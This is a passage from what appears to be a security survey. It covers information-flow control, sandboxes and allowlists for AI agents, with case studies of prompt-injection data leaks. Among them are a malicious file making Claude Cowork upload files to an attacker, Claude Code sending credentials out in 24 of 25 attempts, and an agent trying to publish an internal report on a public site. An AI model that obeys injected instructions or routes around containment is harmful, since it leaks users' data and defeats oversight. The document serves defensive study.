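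Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the separate model makes a mistake. The system depends heavily on that model's verdicts. When they replaced the verdicts with automatic blocking, the agent completed no harmless tasks, because the simulated owners ignored every request for permission. With automatic approval, 24.9% of the sensitive items leaked in the shared-page attack. The labels determined when a check was necessary, but a language model still had to decide whether the text revealed protected information.

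### Trusted tools and side channels

The guarantees of all these systems depend on assumptions about what surrounds the labels:

| System | What must be trustworthy | What its authors leave out |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | The user's messages, the models, and the tools' descriptions | What an observer can infer from the order of tool calls, their timing or the length of network packets |
| PRUDENTIA | The user, the planning model and the tools' code | Poisoned tools, malicious instructions from a trusted source, and the model's own errors |
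| FLOWSEAL | The agent and the tools' code | Prompt injection, poisoned tools, and side channels such as traffic analysis |

According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL makes the same assumptions as PRUDENTIA about the user, planner and tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) says that CaMeL's restricted Python still includes features that prevent strong guarantees about information flow, such as error handling that changes what the program does next.

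Costa and colleagues deliberately left out the order of tool calls. FIDES enforces a property called explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent passes along but not what an observer infers from which calls it makes. Full noninterference would cover both, but it would essentially forbid the agent from writing anywhere public after it had called a tool that might read something secret.

*SPA* (2026) goes further than FIDES on implicit flows. If the agent takes a step only because of something confidential, that step inherits the confidential label. SPA also treats displaying an answer to the user as a destination with its own policy, whereas FIDES by default checks only tool calls. This could help with answers that contain remote images, but only if the software also counts the image's server as a reader, since the user is presumably allowed to see the answer.

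### Label explosion

A conventional program can combine two variables and leave a third alone, so the software can label each result according to the data used to produce it. A language model processes its whole context at once. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that, for now, the only safe assumption is that the model's output carries all the labels on its inputs. If those labels list permitted readers, each new document can only shrink the group allowed to see what the agent writes. After the agent has spent a morning reading varied files, that group may include only its user. The labels are then correct but useless, as happened with the floating labels on military workstations.

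One reply is to divide the work between separate models, so that a label spreads only through the contexts that need the data. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with thousands of invented tasks and no language model. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran in a context that already had a sensitive label. That share fell when they used more agents, let agents communicate directly, or gave the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents.

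Direct communication between agents is hard to monitor because the number of links grows quickly. Five agents that can all talk to one another have 10 links, while twenty have 190. Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design reduces the problem but cannot remove it. In the runs where 10 of the 20 calls introduced sensitive data, the share of calls labelled sensitive could never fall below 50%. The study measured how far labels spread, not how many real tasks would fail.

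Another approach is to work out which inputs influenced an answer. In a test with a small model, Qwen3-8B, *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. Each miss could remove a label that the data should have kept, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. Costa and colleagues mention a more cautious method, in which software identifies the influential inputs and has the model write its answer again from those alone. The new answer cannot copy from a document that the model did not receive.

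Labels could also record *how much* information an output carries. FIDES does this in a simple way, ranking a yes-or-no answer below a choice from a list, and a choice from a list below free text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes finer estimates, perhaps by removing an input and measuring how the agent's behaviour changes. A small amount of information is a good reason to let untrusted data through, because a single bit can hardly contain an instruction, but it is a weaker reason to release confidential data, because some secrets are just as small.

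The remaining problem is declassification, which means deliberately releasing something despite its label. Almost every useful agent needs it, even just to tell a customer when a refund will arrive. The hard part is deciding who or what may authorise the release. FLOWSEAL leaves that decision to a separate model, which can make mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let PRUDENTIA's users declassify a whole document, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Users approve individual calls instead, which brings back some of the confirmation prompts that IFC was meant to reduce.

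### Checking the tools themselves

IFC can also fail because a tool does something that its description omits. *APPA* (2026), an IFC system for agents, accommodates tools that nobody has annotated, but its rules still rely on a "contract" that states what each tool does. In April 2026 a group at Brown University proposed obtaining such information from the tool's code. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, combine two techniques:

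1. Before anyone uses the tool, a program analyses its code and produces a "synopsis", a list of everything the code might do to files or the network and which inputs affect each action.
2. The tool's developer wraps each such action in a small sandbox, which checks the actual file path or network destination when the tool runs. The analysis confirms that the sandboxes are in place and that nothing in the code can alter their settings.

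The agent's own software compares the synopsis with a policy before every call, and sends the sandboxes their settings along with the request.

Their example is a tool described only as writing text to a file. It also sends its own name and the length of the text to a metrics service, so its synopsis lists effects on both a file and the network. A policy for confidential code permits writing in the project's folder but forbids network traffic, so the agent's software refuses the call. The file write might have been acceptable, but the path arrives only with the request, so checking it requires the sandbox as well as code analysis.

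Adam and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions in three scenarios, each with a wanted and an unwanted version. In the first, the agent saves a configuration file in the right or the wrong place. In the second, a developer edits code with or without the hidden metrics. In the third, the agent publishes a project that may contain a secret key.

| Protection | Wanted versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
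|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

These results are preliminary. The researchers chose the scenarios and supplied the right policy for each call, so the test shows the method can enforce a good policy but not that a company could write one. The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust, and Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms with Python or JavaScript. The analysis also stops where a tool calls a database, a shell command or a web service. The sandboxes filter network traffic by domain, so they can't distinguish reading a post on a social media site from publishing one. For a tool on someone else's server, the user would need hardware-backed proof that the server is running the analysed code.

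Even so, this is the only one of these proposals that would help with the weather tool that reported each query to an analytics service, because the others assume that a tool does what it claims.

### Where the labels stop

IFC would have blocked some of the leaks in earlier cases and missed others:

| Case | Would a check of readers have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| An agent copies a salary into a public pull request | Yes, if the software looks up whether the repository is public |
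| An agent copies private data into a support ticket's text field | Only if the software's list of readers includes the customer who sees that field |
| An agent's answer contains a remote image | Only if the software checks answers and counts the image's server as a reader |
| A colleague opens a folder to an auditor a week after the agent saves a file there | No, because the list of readers was correct at the time |

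So these systems consider only the part of the environment that software can look up when the agent makes a call, such as the members of a folder, the recipients of a message or the path of a file. They leave out the people and programs that handle the data afterwards. Because the label exists only inside the software that tracks it, a synced laptop, a backup or an outside log processor receives the file without the label, and nothing there checks whether the next reader is Ana or Ben.

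## Blocking traffic at the boundary: sandboxes and allowlists

Information-flow control needs a correct list of readers for every place where an agent can write. A sandbox removes the need for most of those lists because it gives the agent's programs no general network access. Most destinations are therefore unreachable, regardless of what the agent has read or how its tools are labelled. The operator puts the few destinations the work requires on an allowlist.

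### A sandbox with one way out

Networking is "default-deny" when the sandbox refuses every connection that no rule permits. Anthropic documents a typical design for Claude Code:

1. The operating system starts the agent's command without a direct route to the network.
2. A proxy, a program that makes connections for other programs, runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox. It is the command's only way out.
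3. The command asks the proxy to connect it to a named host, such as a site that distributes software packages.
4. The proxy looks for the name on its lists of allowed and denied hosts. Depending on the result and the user's settings, it connects, refuses or waits for a decision.
5. If the rules allow the host, the proxy looks up its address. It refuses the connection if the name leads back to the user's own computer.

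These limits apply to the command and every program it starts, so the harness doesn't have to predict what a command will do. Claude Code's early list of safe commands relied on such predictions, which were sometimes wrong.

The proxy looks up only names that have passed the check, so the design also prevents the leaks through name lookups that were possible in ChatGPT's code environment and AWS's sandbox. In the setup Anthropic describes for companies that host agents themselves, the container has no network of its own, so lookups from inside it fail. Programs that ignore the proxy, including most database drivers, can't connect even to an allowed host.

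### Destination, account and content

Whether a request leaks data depends on which service it goes to, whose account there receives it and what it contains. The proxy in the steps above checks only the service.

| Question | What the control has to examine | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this service allowed? | The host's name | Which of the service's customers receives the data |
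| Is this the right account? | Details inside the request, which encryption normally hides | Who else can read what is in that account |
| May this content go there? | The whole request, and the list of people allowed to read the data | Secrets that the agent has reworded |

A large online service keeps data for many unrelated parties at one address. A company's private code and a stranger's public repository are both on github.com, so a rule for that domain covers both, even though very different groups of people can read them. Some services also pass data on, as Teams did in EchoLeak.

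Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw that let a malicious file cause Claude to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. An outsider reported the flaw, and it has since been fixed. Cowork cannot work without Anthropic's service, so that service had to be on the allowlist, and the proxy allowed the upload as designed. The allowlist test in *Silent Egress* did not cover this kind of leak.

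The fix was a second proxy that reads requests to Anthropic and passes only those carrying the session's own credential. It runs on the user's machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning it permits everything an agent can do through the listed service.

A control can check more than the destination if its designers know the service well. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes such a control for the cloud version of Claude Code. The control handles all traffic for Git, the system that tracks changes to code. It verifies the session's credential and checks that the agent sends changes only to the branch set for that session. It then adds the real GitHub credential, so that credential is never in the sandbox. This works because Git requests have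 a known structure. A company would need a separate control for each service its agents use.

Checking content is harder still. Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default. An experimental setting makes it do so, but only to swap placeholder passwords for real ones, and it doesn't filter content. Anthropic warns that the proxy relies on the host name the program supplies, so code in the sandbox might reach hosts that are not on the allowlist. For a stronger guarantee, it advises installing a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but that proxy would have the same difficulty with reworded secrets as other data-loss prevention software.

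### What current products enclose

The word "sandbox" refers to quite different boundaries. The table compares three coding tools (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Zed) with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT.

| Product | Default | Inside the boundary | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sandbox off; once on, it starts with no allowed hosts | Shell commands and the programs they start | File and web tools, MCP servers, and scripts that Claude Code runs automatically |
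| Codex on a user's computer | Sandbox on, network off | Commands and the programs they start | Web search and connected apps, which have their own controls |
| Codex in the cloud | Network on during setup, then off | The agent's work in its container | Setup scripts, which run first with full internet access |
| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | Off; once on, browsing uses only stored pages | Browsing, images in answers, file downloads, agent mode and similar features | Codex, and apps that a company's administrator has enabled |
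| Zed | Network blocked for sandboxed tools until the user approves a host | The terminal and web-fetching tools | The agent's other tools, extensions, agents from other companies and the user's own terminal |

Anthropic says that Claude Code's sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary". Its list of allowed hosts applies to shell commands but not to the tool that fetches web pages, which follows separate permission rules. Users who want one boundary around everything have to run Claude Code itself in a container or virtual machine. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, and on Windows it always does so unless the user installs a Linux environment. Claude may also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and a user's standing approval for the command also covers the retry. Administrators can turn off both the fallback and the retries.

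According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, turning on network access in Codex gives it unrestricted access unless the user also turns on a proxy, which starts with an empty allowlist. The proxy blocks host names that resolve to private addresses, but OpenAI says an attacker who controls name lookups might get around this. Where that is a concern, OpenAI recommends adding lower-level network controls.

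The cloud version downloads what it needs during setup and removes stored secrets before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a ready-made allowlist of about 70 domains for users who want the agent to have internet access while it works. The list includes github.com, google.com and azure.com, so it grants many capabilities on Anthropic's view of allowlists. Users can also limit the agent to request types that normally only read data. This blocks ordinary uploads, but the agent can still send data in the address of a page it requests.

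OpenAI is stricter with its own staff's use of Codex. It reports that it allows expected destinations, blocks others outright, such as a public text-sharing site, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones (OpenAI, 2026).

**Zed** lets the user approve individual hosts on Macs and Linux. On Windows, the sandbox needs a Linux environment, and the user can only allow all network access or none. Zed's *Sandboxing* says that if the necessary Linux component is missing, the editor may run a command unprotected and show a warning. It also warns that a file the agent writes inside the sandbox may later run outside it, for example when the user builds the project, and recommends reviewing the agent's changes first.

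OpenAI launched its Lockdown Mode setting for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. It is meant to stop the last stage of an attack, when data leaves, but an injected instruction can still distort an answer. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* says that data may still get out through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. Users with personal accounts can also switch the setting off for a single chat.

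In company workspaces, administrators decide which apps remain available. OpenAI advises them not to let even a trusted app write anything unless they can confirm that no attacker could see the effect. It rates writing as a medium risk if only trusted people can see the result. An administrator who follows this advice has to work out who could see the result of each write action.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) also introduces an "Elevated Risk" label, which appears beside a short list of features, such as network access in Codex, with an explanation of what changes and when the feature is appropriate. The label doesn't block anything. It describes a change to the agent's environment instead of a single action, which makes it easier to apply correctly, because turning on the network exposes an agent to more risk whatever it does next. OpenAI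 plans to remove the label from a feature once the safeguards are good enough for general use, so a missing label will partly reflect OpenAI's opinion of its own defences.

### Official advice

Government agencies mostly favour isolation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends denying network connections by default where possible and not relying only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. The news site DIGIT reports that the NCSC wants every agent in a sandbox and, for particularly high-risk work, recommends a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance.

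That resembles Lampson's total isolation, but loading the material beforehand makes it practical for more tasks. Codex's cloud version works similarly. The method suits tasks whose requirements can be listed at the start, such as fixing a bug in a project with known dependencies.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies, points out that an agent's tools, data sources and memory can each introduce weaknesses. Several of these are outside the boundary in the products above. The Frontier Model Forum considers NIST's general security frameworks still relevant to sandboxes and rules on outgoing traffic, but says existing frameworks were not designed for the new problems that agents raise.

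### The cost of isolation

Some ordinary work fails inside a sandbox. Docker, a tool for running software in containers, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and neither do many programs that connect to databases. A user can exempt a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with all of the user's access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

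The vendors' documents give the number of prompts but not of failed tasks, so they do not show how much less an agent can do without a network. The loss must vary a great deal between agents, since a coding agent can edit files and run many tests offline, while an agent that books travel can do almost nothing.

Practical problems led Anthropic to run less of Cowork inside its sandbox. At first, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cowork was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop out, leaving inside only the code that the agent runs. It also moved out the MCP servers installed on the user's computer, partly because some of them needed to reach other local programs. Anthropic says moving the agent loop had little effect on security because the virtual machine still restricts the agent's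 code. Companies also complained that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can now export logs afterwards, which Anthropic acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring.

Isolation reduces the number of decisions users face. Adding the sandbox to Claude Code cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the approval rate at 97%.

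An experiment in the same article gives better evidence of carelessness than the high approval rate, since most commands are harmless and careful users would approve them too. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%). Their rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked the command in 937 of the 1,053 cases (89%).

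These testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than developers who were. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it makes auto mode. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, so they can evidently pay attention when a question seems worth answering. But the experiment suggests that fewer prompts would not be enough. An 84% cut would turn 100 prompts into 16 and keep users in the more attentive part of a session, but even in that part the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

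A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. When prompts are skipped in this mode, the sandbox's proxy also lets commands connect to hosts that are not on the allowlist, unless someone has turned on a stricter setting. NVIDIA instead recommends requiring a new approval each time an agent tries to make a connection that the sandbox would otherwise block, and considers a single approval that covers later connections inadequate. This would prevent an old approval from permitting a new leak, but it would also produce so many prompts that people stop reading them. A strict allowlist that blocks unknown hosts without asking avoids both problems, but causes more tasks to fail.

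### Isolation or better labels?

Model Context Protocol's maintainers see two camps among the protocol's users: developers who rely on sandboxing instead of confirmations, and companies adopting agents, which want more annotations than the protocol offers.

The first camp can point out that a boundary works regardless of why a leak happens. In a controlled exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that look for a conflict with the user's wishes had no conflict to detect, because the user had supplied the instruction. A rule blocking that server would have stopped every attempt without anyone having to label the commands correctly.

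Companies reply that isolating an agent stops it from doing the work they pay for. An agent that updates customer records and answers tickets has to reach the systems that hold them. Blocking those systems makes the agent useless, but if the company allows them, the boundary does not control which records an outsider can see. OpenAI accepted part of this argument when it let administrators keep selected apps available in Lockdown Mode because some critical work depends on them.

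There is demand for labels, but little software uses them. The protocol's maintainers reported in March 2026 that no client let users filter tools by their annotations. The closest widely used equivalent was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of the server's users had turned on.

Auto mode falls between the two camps. Before the agent sends code to a repository, auto mode checks whether the repository is public, private or trusted, since the same action "can be routine or an exfiltration depending on where it lands". In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. The coding agents that posted internal screenshots in public repositories had made a similar mistake.

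Such a check can still be wrong, and *How we contain Claude across products* describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. It also advises developers to contain an agent first and steer the model's behaviour second. Claude Code's defaults do not follow that advice. Since August, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise, but the sandbox is off until someone turns it on.

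The two camps are partly talking about different tools. A company can confine shell commands on its own computers without labels. A remote MCP server runs on someone else's computer, where the company's sandbox has no effect, and the operator can change what the server does after the company has approved it. The company can block the connection or limit what its account there may do. If the company allows the agent to write through that server, it still has to know who can read the result.
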